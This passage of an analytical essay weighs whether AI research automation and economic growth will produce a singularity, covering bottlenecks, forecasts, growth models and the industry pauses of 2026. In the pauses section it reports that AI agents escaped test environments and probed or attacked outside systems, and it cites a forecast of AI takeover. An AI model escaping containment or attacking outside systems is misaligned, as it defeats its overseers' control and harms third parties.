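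Bottlenecks can also lie within the software. Suppose training involves two necessary processes that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. No matter how much AI improves that one, overall efficiency can at most double. Cunningham's team expects this to produce "growth spurts" that stall until AI starts to improve the other part as well. The parts most likely to lag are those where testing a change is slow and expensive, such as the basic design of a model.

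Training data may be harder to replace than labour. In mathematics and coding, where answers are easy to verify, AI can generate its own problems and keep the answers that pass a check. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* describes how well this has worked. Other data need people to obtain them. An AI system may soon write all of a company's code, but Hindustan Times suggests it could be some time before one can negotiate to buy a collection of undigitised scientific papers.

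METR reported no sign of bottlenecks large enough to stop AI progress at Anthropic from accelerating over the next year. This is the best evidence so far against an immediate limit, although Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects models to improve at AI research as they did at mathematics, where they went from failing at simple addition to solving famous problems in about three years. He argues that both fields reward persistence and still have many easy discoveries left to make, as Noahpinion reports. But mathematicians can often check a proof without running an experiment, so the comparison works best for the parts of AI research that need few experiments.

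### Observed generation times

Ord's generation times, from seconds to decades, are illustrations rather than measurements. METR's report gives real dates for three unreleased Anthropic models. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic finished training the first in July 2026, the second in August or September, and the third in September or October, so a new model was ready every month or two.

The full loop probably takes longer. If training runs overlap, a model that is ready in late August can't have helped plan one already halfway through training. These dates also don't separate the initial training from the later stages, in which engineers refine a model's behaviour. The loop through chips is slower still. The world's supply of AI computing power doubles about every seven months, but that rate doesn't measure how long it takes to design a better chip with AI's help and then manufacture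 it.

If software triples in efficiency every year and a generation takes two months, each generation is 20% more efficient than the last. To make software progress ten times as fast, each generation would have to be more than six times as efficient as the last, or take only about six days. Six-day generations look impossible while a large training run takes weeks, so a tenfold acceleration would need far bigger gains per generation or many quick improvements between major training runs.

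### Forecasts of automated AI research

In August 2025, METR asked experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding forecasting records) about effective compute, which combines computing power with software efficiency. The median expert gave a 20% chance that its growth rate would triple by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8%. Many people who build AI expected more. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers at about the same time. Their paper, *AI Researchers’ Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), describes a common belief that AI will surpass every earlier technological revolution because it can automate research on itself.

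Forecasts became bolder in 2026. In May, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, estimated a 60% chance that an AI system could build its own successor without human help by the end of 2028. In September he joined more than twenty researchers, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, in a paper warning that the pace of AI progress could become uncontrollable. They wrote that, according to some tentative extrapolations, AI will automate months-long research projects by mid-2028. Pachocki also said he hoped the industry would slow down (Kahn 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*).

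METR's November report led several forecasters to predict earlier dates. The AI researcher Paul Christiano now expects very rapid progress soon and thinks AI systems could take over within six to twelve months. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi puts the chance of fully automated AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, but would be surprised if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028. These forecasters have seen much the same public evidence, most of it from one company over one year.

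## Whether faster AI research would speed up technology as a whole

Even if AI systems do all AI research by 2028, as the boldest of these forecasters predict, that alone would not confirm Vinge's claim, which was about progress in general. Better software does not cure a disease or build a power station on its own, because people or machines still have to run the experiments, obtain the materials and persuade people to use the results.

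### More's objection

The philosopher Max More made this point in 1998, in comments on Vinge's idea that he sent to Hanson. More had no doubt that machines would one day match human intelligence, but he argued that a machine that thought like a person, only much faster, would still have to wait for its experiments and would still need slower people to cooperate. He thought a few such machines would make little difference. He expected "a Surge, not a Singularity", in which millions of them working together would bring swift improvements but no sharp break with the past. Even a superintelligence, he argued, would need money and would mostly have to work at the pace of the organisations around it.

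More's best evidence was that businesses had used computers for decades, but productivity had only recently begun to rise, as firms reorganised their work around them. The one exception he allowed was that physical change might come quickly if advanced robots and nanotechnology arrived before superintelligence did.

Suppose a new drug takes ten years to develop, five of them spent thinking and five on laboratory work and clinical trials. If the thinking became instant, the laboratory work and trials would still take five years, so the project would go only twice as fast.

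The example is a little too pessimistic. Better thinking could also shorten the trials, for instance by weeding out drugs that are going to fail. And a company with plenty of cheap AI workers could run ten times as many trials at once, if it could pay for them and find the patients. It would then finish far more drugs a year, although each would still take five years. Waiting slows progress most where each experiment depends on the result of the last.

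### Why the elasticity of substitution matters

Economists call inputs complements when having more of one is little use without more of the other. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace the other. If thinking becomes 1% cheaper relative to experiments, an elasticity of 2 means researchers use about 2% more thinking for each experiment. An elasticity of 0.5 means they use about 0.5% more, and an elasticity of zero means they don't change the mix.

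In the table's hypothetical case, a laboratory spends half its budget on thinking and half on experiments, and then the price of thinking falls by 99%.

| Elasticity | Research per dollar | Share of budget now spent on thinking | Research per dollar if thinking were free |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 times as much | 1% | 2 times as much |
| 0.5 | 3.3 times | 9% | 4 times |
| 1 | 10 times | 50% | No limit |
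| 2 | About 50 times | 99% | No limit |

The drug project corresponds to the first row. With any elasticity below 1, experiments end up taking nearly all the money, and making thinking even cheaper hardly helps. With an elasticity above 1, thinking comes to dominate the budget, and research keeps pace with the growth in thinking. An economist can therefore learn which case applies by checking whether an input's share of spending rises or falls as it gets cheaper.

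The check can mislead in the early years of a new technology. Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026), in *Is Software Eating the World?*, point out that firms have to redesign their work before they can make good use of AI. Until they do, spending shares understate how far AI will eventually replace other inputs.

### Nordhaus's tests

*Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015), by the economist William Nordhaus, applies this reasoning to the whole American economy. Nordhaus defined the singularity as the time when economic growth passes 20% a year, somewhat below the usual 30% threshold for explosive growth. He first observed that the economy "does not run on bits alone". Digital products can't replace food, and making most goods takes labour, energy and raw materials as well as information.

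In one model, firms combine labour with information capital, meaning computers and software. Labour stays fixed, information capital becomes 10% more productive every year, and the elasticity of substitution between them is 1.25. Growth rises slowly at first, then very steeply after about 70 years. Overcoming Bias' *Failed Singularity Model* notes that this happens even though the rate of innovation never changes. Growth accelerates because production gradually shifts from labour, which is fixed in quantity and doesn't improve, to information capital, which keeps improving and which the economy can produce more of. Labour's share of income shrinks towards zero, but wages still grow by 200% in year 80.

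This kind of explosion requires neither recursive self-improvement nor greater-than-human intelligence. But if the elasticity were below 1, the same 10% a year would eventually make no difference to growth.

Nordhaus derived seven signs of an approaching singularity, one from consumers' spending and six from production, and looked for them in American data.

| Sign of an approaching singularity | What the data showed | Result |
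|---|---|---|
| Consumers spend a rising share on goods that are getting cheaper | The share fell slightly between 1929 and 2012 | Fail |
| Productivity growth rises | It averaged 1.3% a year from 1949 to 2014, with a slight decline | Fail |
| Capital's share of income rises | It rose by 0.47 percentage points a year after 2000 | Pass |
| Capital goods get cheaper, relative to wages, at an increasing rate | They got cheaper by 1.5% a year in the 1990s, then by 0.5% | Fail |
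| Capital grows much faster than output | It grew slightly more slowly | Fail |
| Information capital becomes a larger share of all capital | Intellectual property rose from 4.6% in 1990 to 6.4% in 2012, though information equipment fell from 4.5% to 3.7% | Pass |
| Wage growth rises | It fell from 2.0% a year in the 1990s to 1.1% | Fail |

Even the two tests that were passed imply that a singularity is distant. In the simulation, growth reaches 20% a year at about the time capital's share of income reaches 80%. If that share rises by 0.47 percentage points a year, this would happen in about 2100, give or take 20 years, though Nordhaus's summary table gives 100 years from the time of writing, or about 2115. Information capital would take more than a century to become dominant. Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near, but he called this tentative and suggested continuing to repeat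 the tests.

The failures are better evidence than the dates, because growth in Nordhaus's own model changes little for decades and then rises sharply. Extending a straight line from the early decades would therefore predict the singularity too late. A reader in the forum discussion *Are we approaching the singularity?* also objected that Nordhaus had relied on a fairly small amount of short-term data.

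Others suspected that the statistics were missing the gains. Hal Varian, then Google's chief economist, thought productivity was surging in ways that nobody could measure well. Nordhaus replied that businesses buy 77% of information technology, so any benefit should show up in their output. Consumers' purchases of the technology came to about 2.5% of the economy. He calculated that even if statisticians underestimated progress in these products by 10% a year, they would understate total growth by only 0.025 percentage points, but the correct figure is 0.25. An error of that size could hide a modest improvement in productivity growth, but not a rise toward 20%.

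### The tests in 2026

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab now runs a monthly version of the tests that Nordhaus published in 2021. In July 2026, its *Tracking the economic singularity* rated two of twelve indicators as strong evidence of a transformation, four as mild and six as neutral. It found no decisive evidence overall. Growth in output and productivity was neutral, while real interest rates and electricity generation were among the mild signs.

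The two strong indicators closely resemble the two tests that the economy passed in Nordhaus's 2015 analysis: capital's share of income, and the share of software and research in business assets. Both have continued their earlier upward trends. The lab compares each indicator with a trend that it holds flat after 2010, so steady growth at the old rate is enough for a rating of "strong". These ratings therefore don't show that AI has changed anything. The lab also dropped one of Nordhaus's tests, the ratio of capital to output, because highly productive machines could make the ratio fall. For the same reason, his negative result on that test is weak evidence against a singularity.

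The lab's director, Erik Brynjolfsson, was more optimistic in February. According to Fortune (2026), he estimated that American productivity had risen by about 2.7% in 2025, nearly double the average of the previous decade, and took this as a sign that investment in AI was starting to pay off. CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* offers another explanation. When firms cut surplus hours after a disruption, output per hour rises without any new technology. Capital input also grew more slowly than in 2013–2019, which would be surprising if new machines had caused the gain. Haver Analytics finds that the large fall in labour's share of income that many people expect from AI had not begun by early 2026.

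### Weak links

Economists call a task a "weak link" if it limits the whole product however well people do everything else. In 1986 the space shuttle Challenger was lost with everyone aboard because a rubber seal called an O-ring failed, and better engines or computers could not have made up for the bad seal. In Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), Charles Jones remarks that a desktop computer is roughly 100 million times as powerful as the best machines of the early 1970s, but its user is not 100 million times as productive.

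Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones modeled AI's effect on growth in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019). In their model, as machines take over more tasks, the remaining ones can still hold back growth. They also found that growth could become explosive if AI took over every task in producing both goods and ideas.

Jones and Tonetti (2026) try to quantify this in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* In their model, a machine can completely replace a person at a task, but one task is a poor substitute for another. They set the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.3. As evidence that it is below 1, they note that computers' share of American business income fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, while computing power grew enormously.

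They then ask what would happen if AI did some of the work infinitely well. Software accounts for about 2% of the economy, and perfecting it would raise output by about 2% if the elasticity were 0.5, and by less if it were 0.3. Perfecting all the cognitive work that people now do, about a third of the economy, would raise output by 18%.

The second figure assumes that the people who used to do the cognitive work don't take other jobs. If they all moved to the remaining jobs and did them as well as everyone else, the same equation would give a gain of nearly 50%. The size of the gain therefore depends heavily on where the displaced workers go, though even the larger gain would be a one-off and not an explosion.

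Retraining matters even more when AI takes over nearly everything. Suppose people do all the work in an economy, and machines then take over 95% of the tasks and do them infinitely well. Output rises less than fourfold if workers don't change tasks, but about 72-fold if they all move to the remaining 5%. A 72-fold rise means growth of about 9% a year if it takes 50 years, or about 30% a year if it takes 16. Weak links would eventually slow growth again, but it could be explosive before then if automation came fast enough and people could change jobs as quickly.

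Jones and Tonetti expect automation to come slowly. If it continues at its historical pace, growth in the United States rises from about 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than without the acceleration. In a second scenario, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, and incomes become infinite in about 2060 if machines eventually do everything. But that scenario starts with growth of 4.2% a year, about twice the actual American rate.

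The paper's historical estimates are shaky because they rely on ChatGPT's answers about which tasks machines had taken over and when, a measurement the paper itself calls "heroic". These estimates imply that machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people since 1950. If the true pace of automation was half what ChatGPT reported, that minimum falls to 0.1 points a year.

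Bayesian Investor (2026) argues in *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* that even the fast scenario is too slow. The author puts growth in that scenario at 13% a year by 2040 but expects at least 30%, because automation will come earlier. Both sides accept that a few remaining human tasks could hold back the whole economy, but they disagree about how long those tasks will last. Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that growth will accelerate only once machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links, since people still have to decide which hypothesis a computer should test.

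### If machines could do everything

In 1965 the economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon predicted that computers would be able to do anything a person can, but expected productivity to rise only at about its usual pace. Although his own tests were negative, Nordhaus thought Simon was wrong to expect both, because productivity would probably accelerate a great deal if computers could replace people completely.

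Tom Davidson (*Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, 2021) and Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu (*Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, 2023) use growth models to argue that AI workers would restore the feedback loop between output and ideas that falling birth rates broke. Epoch AI's GATE model (2025) also includes investment decisions. Companies buy computing power, which lets AI take over more tasks, and the extra output pays for more computing power.

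Full automation alone might not produce much growth, though. Suppose machines do all the work, including building more machines, and that it takes $2.50 of machines and buildings to produce $1 of output a year, roughly as it does now. If people invest 20% of output, the stock of machines and buildings grows by 8% a year before wear and tear. If 5% of it wears out each year, the stock grows by 3%, and so does the economy, which is about as fast as today.

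Explosive growth would require the machines to become more productive or people to invest much more. Growth would reach 30% after about 15 years if the machines' output per dollar rose by 10% a year, and after about 50 years if it rose by 3% a year. The Stanford lab likewise describes growth, once labour no longer limits output, as exponential with fixed technology and faster than exponential if technology improves. Hanson (1998) argued in *Is a singularity just around the corner?* that a technology could bring very fast growth soon only if it greatly raised the return on investment, because people would otherwise prefer to spend their money now.

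Raw materials and energy could also become weak links. Nordhaus thought that firms could in principle cut their use of resources as fast as production rose, and noted that the energy needed for a calculation had fallen by a factor of about ten trillion since the 1940s. But computing is an extreme case. The amount of steel needed to build a bridge, for example, has fallen far less. Erdil and Besiroglu concluded that explosive growth was plausible if AI could broadly replace human labour, but cautioned against high confidence in it, partly because of physical bottlenecks and regulation.

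### More code, but not much more software

Programming is the best place to look for weak links now, because AI has changed it more than almost any other job. Demirer, Musolff and Yang, in research that MIT Sloan reported in September 2026, found that AI tools had raised coding activity by up to 180%. Releases of finished software rose by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match. A 2026 study by He and colleagues found that developers' pull requests (proposed changes to a shared program, which others normally review) rose to 2.09 times their earlier level.

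A weak-link model can explain the gap between coding and releases. If coding makes up a little over a third of the work behind a release and becomes 2.8 times as fast, while the rest stays at the same speed, the whole job becomes about 1.3 times as fast. The rest includes deciding what to build, testing it and reviewing other people's changes. The comparison is rough because the 2.8 comes from a 180% increase in activity, which is the top of a range, and more activity isn't the same as faster work. Some of the extra code may also have little value.

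The downloads suggest a different limit, the time people have to try new programs. Some of the new software, such as a small program a company writes for itself, may be useful without appearing in public download figures. But there is little sign so far that users are getting nearly three times as much useful software.

Software should be easy to speed up, because copying a program costs almost nothing and testing one rarely requires a laboratory. If the other steps already hold programmers back, they should matter even more for drugs, power stations and houses. The results therefore support More's view of the present, and they are a good reason not to assume that doubling the speed of AI research would double the speed of technological change.

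Today's AI tools speed up some of a programmer's tasks, but people still do the rest, so studies of these tools can't show what would happen under full automation, with AI also choosing the products, testing them and approving the changes. The studies also contain no evidence about robots. If robots and their factories could every two years build complete copies of themselves and of the mines and power stations that supply them, the robot economy could grow by about 41% a year even if AI software never improved again.

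## Whether developers' goals and economic incentives lead to the threshold

Before robots could copy themselves, somebody would have to design and pay for the first ones. Vinge was sure that people would. He wrote that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will", even if every government understood the threat and feared it.

### Vinge's argument from competition

Vinge's argument has three premises:

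- Somebody is trying to create superhuman intelligence, or is taking steps that add up to it.
- Each step pays for whoever takes it.
- Nobody can hold back, because a ban only lets others get there first.

Vinge thought the economic, military or even artistic advantage of each advance in automation was so compelling that banning it would only change who got it first. He mentioned the fictional law in Frank Herbert's *Dune* against building a machine "in the form of the mind of man", and didn't expect a real one to work any better.

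If every step toward superhuman intelligence is profitable, nobody has to aim for it, because people will get there in pursuit of ordinary profits. But if some of the steps lose money, somebody has to want the result badly enough to cover the losses.

### What developers are trying to build

Some developers say they strongly want to reach the threshold. OpenAI's 2018 charter describes its goal as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. In *Research acceleration*, a post from September 2026, OpenAI gave March 2028 as its target for an automated AI researcher. Two months later, its leaders wrote in *People must remain in control of the future* that it was "imperative to continue building smarter AI".

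A company's target indicates where it plans to put its people and computers, but it doesn't show that the goal is reachable, as Good's guess of 1978 demonstrates. Companies also have reasons to announce ambitious targets, which attract investors and researchers.

Some people build AI for its practical uses rather than to create superhuman intelligence for its own sake. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), recalls in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that he trained as a biologist and moved to AI in 2014 because he thought it would become the best way to speed up medical research. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), he also called it "dangerous and ill-advised" for any company to take the final step of the loop, letting a model build its successor with no human involvement. But Vinge's argument requires only one developer to take that step, and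 others may be less cautious.

A more general objection is that people build most technology for limited purposes. Eric Drexler, the engineer who had proposed confining superhuman machines, developed this idea in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He expected AI to arrive as a range of services, each performing a bounded task with limited time and resources. For example, someone who needs a contract translated by Friday has no use for a system with long-term plans of its own.

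The market partly supports Drexler's view. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026) quotes David Sacks, who co-chairs the American president's council on science and technology, describing a "long tail of small custom models" that businesses are adopting. But the best-selling systems are general. Companies found that a single large model could write code, translate contracts and answer customers' questions, so they had less reason to build a separate system for each job. Drexler can reply that a general model still does bounded work if its users give it bounded tasks.

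Drexler's picture is also compatible with very fast progress. He expected AI services to include the development of new AI services, and he thought engineers could automate this work piece by piece until AI research sped up a great deal, without any single machine redesigning itself. If these services together did better research than the world's laboratories, they would pass the capability threshold. His view is therefore more about who would be in control than about how fast technology would advance.

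### Getting there by accident

Vinge thought better networks and interfaces could lead to superhuman intelligence even if their developers had limited purposes and never saw their work that way. He argued that people become, in a sense, more intelligent whenever they gain better access to information or better ways to share it. He called this intelligence amplification, and expected it to be much easier than building a mind from scratch, because people already have minds.

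Vinge listed projects of this kind, including wireless access to computers, software that lets a group work almost as one organism, and chess tournaments open to teams of people and machines. He thought the Internet was advancing fastest and might bring about the Singularity first. Nobody would have to plan the Singularity, since companies were already spending heavily on such projects for commercial reasons.

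Engineers have since built most of what Vinge asked for, so we can check this prediction. Billions of people carry a computer that connects them to each other and to much of the world's knowledge. Yet output per person in rich countries is growing more slowly than in the late 1990s. In chess, teams of people and programs beat programs alone for some years, but programs are now so strong that a human partner adds little.

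Vinge was right that people would take important steps without meaning to. Language models learned largely from text that people had put on the Internet for other reasons, and video gamers paid for much of the early development of the chips used to train the models. The more recent steps, however, came from companies that knew what they were trying to build and spent billions of dollars on it.

### Whether each step pays

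The returns look excellent for the companies that sell AI. OpenAI's annualised revenue, which projects recent sales over a full year, rose from $6 billion in 2024 to more than $20 billion in 2025. Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported in September 2026 that it was nearly $70 billion. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend about $725 billion on capital projects in 2026, 77% more than the year before, according to Financial Times figures reported by Tom's Hardware. Anthropic raised $81 billion in a public share sale in November, the largest on record, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

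The buyers have benefited less. In *The state of AI in 2026*, the consulting firm McKinsey found that 40% of companies with more than $1 billion in revenue were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%.

This figure counts firms, not money, so it would not change if a company's gain grew from 1% of profits to 10%. Competition may also force firms to pass their savings on to customers, so AI could be very useful without raising anyone's profits, and firms would still have to buy it to keep up with their rivals. Even so, AI suppliers can't count on firms to keep doubling their spending if those firms see no benefit.

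These customers also pay for useful products, which need not lead towards greater minds. In *Most AI Value Will Come from Broad Automation, Not from R&D* (2025), Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argued that the largest rewards will come from automating ordinary work. In the United States, spending on research and development is about 3.5% of output, while workers' pay is more than half. Erdil and Barnett also thought that research was harder to automate completely than people assume, because researchers do much more than reason. For example, they handle equipment and coordinate with other people. An AI system that could do all of this could already do many other jobs.

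If they are right, developers will pursue profit in office work, customer service and eventually robots, and AI will spread through the economy before it can take over research. Growth could still become explosive, since AI workers would produce more of everything, including more AI workers. But a single laboratory would be unlikely to advance far ahead while the rest of the world stayed the same.

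However, a company cares about its own returns, which can differ greatly from the returns to society. Private returns to research tend to be too low because inventors usually capture only a small part of the value of their inventions, but a race can make them too high. Suppose several AI companies share a market worth $200 billion a year, and a three-month lead raises one company's share from 20% to 40% while it lasts. The lead brings in an extra $10 billion, most of which would otherwise have gone to rivals, while customers gain only a somewhat better product three months early.

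That company could sensibly spend billions on automating its own research, and so could each of its rivals. If they all succeed, nobody gains a lead, but AI research still speeds up. Amodei writes that American companies at the frontier are rarely more than a few months apart, which is what we would expect from such a race. Erdil and Barnett may well be right about where most of AI's value lies, but that is a poor guide to what the companies will automate first. The aims of selling products and automating research also overlap, because a model that writes better code is more useful both to customers and in AI research.

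### How investment could dry up

Investors might stop funding AI before it reaches a threshold, even if the last step would be enormously profitable. This could happen if, for example, each generation of AI costs three times as much as the one before but brings in only twice as much revenue.

| Generation | Cost ($ billion) | Revenue ($ billion) | Profit or loss ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 20 | +10 |
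| 2 | 30 | 40 | +10 |
| 3 | 90 | 80 | −10 |
| 4 | 270 | 160 | −110 |
| 5 | 810 | 320 | −490 |

If AI could take over its own development only after the fifth generation, investors would have to accept losses of $610 billion to get there. They might do so if they were confident that AI would reach this threshold and that they would keep the profits afterwards. Otherwise, they would stop after the second generation, even with no ban or technical barrier.

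Investors' interests may already favour a slower pace. Reed Albergotti, an editor at the news site Semafor, argues that a slowdown would suit the AI companies because each more capable model costs far more than the last, and investors could more easily see how a company that spent less could make a profit. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, opposes slowing down. UA.News' Chinese edition points out that fewer new models would mean fewer orders for Nvidia's equipment.

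Spending can't keep growing at its present rate for long unless AI itself makes the world economy much larger. If $725 billion keeps growing by 77% a year, in under seven years it will exceed the world's current annual investment of roughly $30 trillion, so growth will have to slow well before then.

A collapse in investment would probably delay progress rather than end it. Funding for AI fell sharply in the 1970s and again in the late 1980s, but researchers continued with smaller budgets while computers became cheaper. The fifth generation in the table would break even if its cost fell from $810 billion to $320 billion, which would take a little under three years if costs halved every two years. But costs may fall more slowly when companies stop buying chips, since chip sales fund the development of better ones.

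### Whether people could hold back

In 2010, Chalmers considered what might prevent a singularity and took human motivation more seriously than most technical obstacles. People might not want to create machines more intelligent than themselves, or others might stop those who do.

People have sometimes held back from a technology. Many countries prohibit human cloning, and no one is known to have cloned a person since the birth of Dolly the sheep in 1996. Vinge could answer that cloning a person brings hardly any competitive advantage. A company that cloned its chief executive would have to wait decades for the result, while automating its accounts would benefit it within a year. The example of cloning therefore doesn't show that people would refuse a very profitable technology.

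Whether two rival companies can both slow down depends on what each prefers. If each would rather race whatever the other does, an agreement to slow down will collapse unless somebody enforces it. If each would rather slow down as long as the other does too, they only need a reliable way to check on each other.

AI companies describe themselves as in the second position. OpenAI complained that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals followed comparable standards, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed giving outside evaluators the same access as employees, partly so that others could verify a company's promises. A company that secretly preferred to race would also have reason to say these things.

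Competition law makes it harder for rivals to slow down together, because a court might treat their agreement as a cartel and punish them. OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether such an agreement would be legal, according to UA.News' Chinese edition. This legal risk supports Vinge's premise.

*AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) quotes Nick Reese, a former Department of Homeland Security official, who would like AI companies to judge success as airlines do, by punctual flights and years without a crash. Airlines compete fiercely but still follow common safety rules, so competition doesn't always stop regulation from working. However, a crash harms the airline's own passengers and can ruin its business, whereas an AI company could profit from a fast, careless release while most of the harm fell on other people.

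### The pauses of 2026

In February, Anthropic weakened its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the precautions it takes as its models become more capable, by dropping a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. According to Semafor, it would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. This is close to Vinge's premise that competition would keep developers from stopping.

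In July, 1,171 employees of AI companies signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and an Anthropic co-founder, Jared Kaplan. The signatories wrote that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for setting a deliberate pace, so that the world could choose to take more time.

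Companies nevertheless held back, mostly after AI agents had escaped their test environments and probed or attacked outside computer systems. The table lists the main cases.

| Company | What it held back | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Release of its Mythos model | February to June |
| OpenAI | Part of its model training | Two weeks in the summer |
| Anthropic | Its riskier training environments | Several weeks in the summer |
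| OpenAI | Training of its most capable models | Late September to 1 October |
| Anthropic | Initial training of its next model | At least six weeks, from November |

Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI also moved resources to safety during its summer pause. The September pause was the company's second in three months, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. OpenAI said the September pause came at a "real competitive cost".

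These pauses refute the strongest version of Vinge's premise, because companies with billions of dollars at stake stopped valuable work while their rivals carried on. But each pause was short, and OpenAI started again once it had strengthened its security, so the pauses were closer to delays than to abandoning the work.

Delaying a model's release may not slow AI research. While a company keeps a model from the public, its own staff can use it to develop the next one, and they may have more computing power because no customers are using the model. Delays in training are more likely to slow this cycle.

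On 12 September, Amodei published an essay arguing that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors, and that companies had to slow down so that safety work could keep up. He proposed starting with evaluators inside each company, followed by coordination among democratic countries and then with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that within nine hours the four biggest AI companies had endorsed a slower pace.

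The American government did not join them. President Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", CBS News reported. On 29 September he and six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

### Since October

OpenAI resumed training on 1 October after it used teams of AI agents to look for ways out of its test environments and fixed the flaws they found, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, Freedom Bunker reports. Anthropic released new versions of two of its models on 9 November.

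At the end of November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next model from November to January to improve its security and alignment (making a model's behaviour fit human values and intentions). *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) adds that no security incident prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary. *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026) reports that the company has also moved dozens of engineers from improving its models' abilities to safety and related work, and is moving more than 100 other employees. Smaller research projects continue and will make up some of the lost time.

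Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that outsiders can't verify any of this, since nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see the training begin. Anthropic had also told prospective investors about the delay in October. The post still accepts that something was postponed, because a false statement in a share prospectus carries legal risk. That reasoning seems fair, but we have only Anthropic's word for how much the delay cost it.

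The stock market does not settle the question either. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, but the rise may reflect buying by index funds rather than a view among investors that the delay had no great cost. An index provider was adding the shares to its global indexes that day, so funds that track those indexes had to buy them.

Amodei says he wants a much longer delay than six weeks. In September he wrote that "an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. But he also estimates that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, so if only the Americans stopped for a year, they would lose their whole lead.

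That calculation assumes that Chinese companies would advance as fast if the Americans stopped. To the extent that they learn from American models and methods, an American pause would slow them too. Vinge's premise is strongest when each rival can advance without help. Amodei wants to limit exports of advanced chips to China while negotiating with its government. The White House has set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, but it does not limit AI training.

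Anthropic's other new measure acts directly on the research loop. After training a model that advances the frontier, the company will wait 14 days before using it in research to make later models more capable. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. In the earlier example, software triples in efficiency every year, with a new generation every two months. If work on each generation could not start until the wait was over, a 14-day wait would reduce the yearly gain from 3 times to about 2.4 times, and a 90-day wait to about 1.6 times. The real effect would be smaller, because people and older models could keep working in the meantime.

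A compulsory wait would also stop the generation time from shrinking towards zero. Ord's theorem implies that this would rule out a finite-time singularity if all the improvement comes from models subject to the rule. Growth could still be explosive, as with the three-month minimum for making chips in the earlier example.

OpenAI's leaders proposed a different limit, on how much more intelligent than people AI may become, which they would relax as safety methods improve. A world that kept to this limit could still pass Vinge's capability threshold, because the limit allows machines to surpass people to some extent. Amodei considers stopping AI development "infeasible and undesirable". The best-known proposals for restraint would make the development of superhuman intelligence slower and safer, but would not prevent it.

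Sacks doubts the companies' motives and calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", because large companies can afford to comply and small ones can't. If he is right, though, the largest developers have a selfish reason to support binding rules, which makes such rules more likely to pass. Anthropic hopes to set an example that other companies will follow. Amodei admits that this works better if Anthropic is in front, although being in front also speeds up the whole field. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic is therefore racing to superintelligence and encouraging others to do the same.

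Ya Libnan reported that by early December, eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, there were no new laws and no real enforcement. This supports Vinge somewhat, but eleven weeks is very little time for a legislature. So far, the evidence suggests that companies can hold back by themselves for a few weeks. Nobody has yet tested whether they could do so for years, or whether governments could make them.

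### What money and rivalry can't change

Vinge's prediction depends on the singularity being possible, and competition can't make it possible. Rulers in Europe paid alchemists for centuries to turn cheap metals into gold. The potential reward was enormous, many people competed for it, and England's 1404 ban did not end the attempts. Some of the work even paid for itself, as when an alchemist in Saxony helped to invent European porcelain in the early 1700s. But nobody made any gold, because chemical reactions can't turn one element into another.

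The comparison with alchemy shows that large investments and determined developers are weak evidence that the goal is possible. It isn't a reason to expect failure, because AI research has a much better record than alchemy. The planned $725 billion could also earn a good return from ordinary products, even if machines never take over their own development.

A company with a bigger budget can hire more researchers and buy more computing power, but the budget does not determine how much effort researchers duplicate or how quickly ideas get harder to find. In Jones's equation, r depends on those two things, and a permanent tenfold rise in research effort improves technology by a factor of 10^r before growth falls back to its old rate. With r at a third, the earlier estimate for the American economy, the improvement is only about 2.2-fold.

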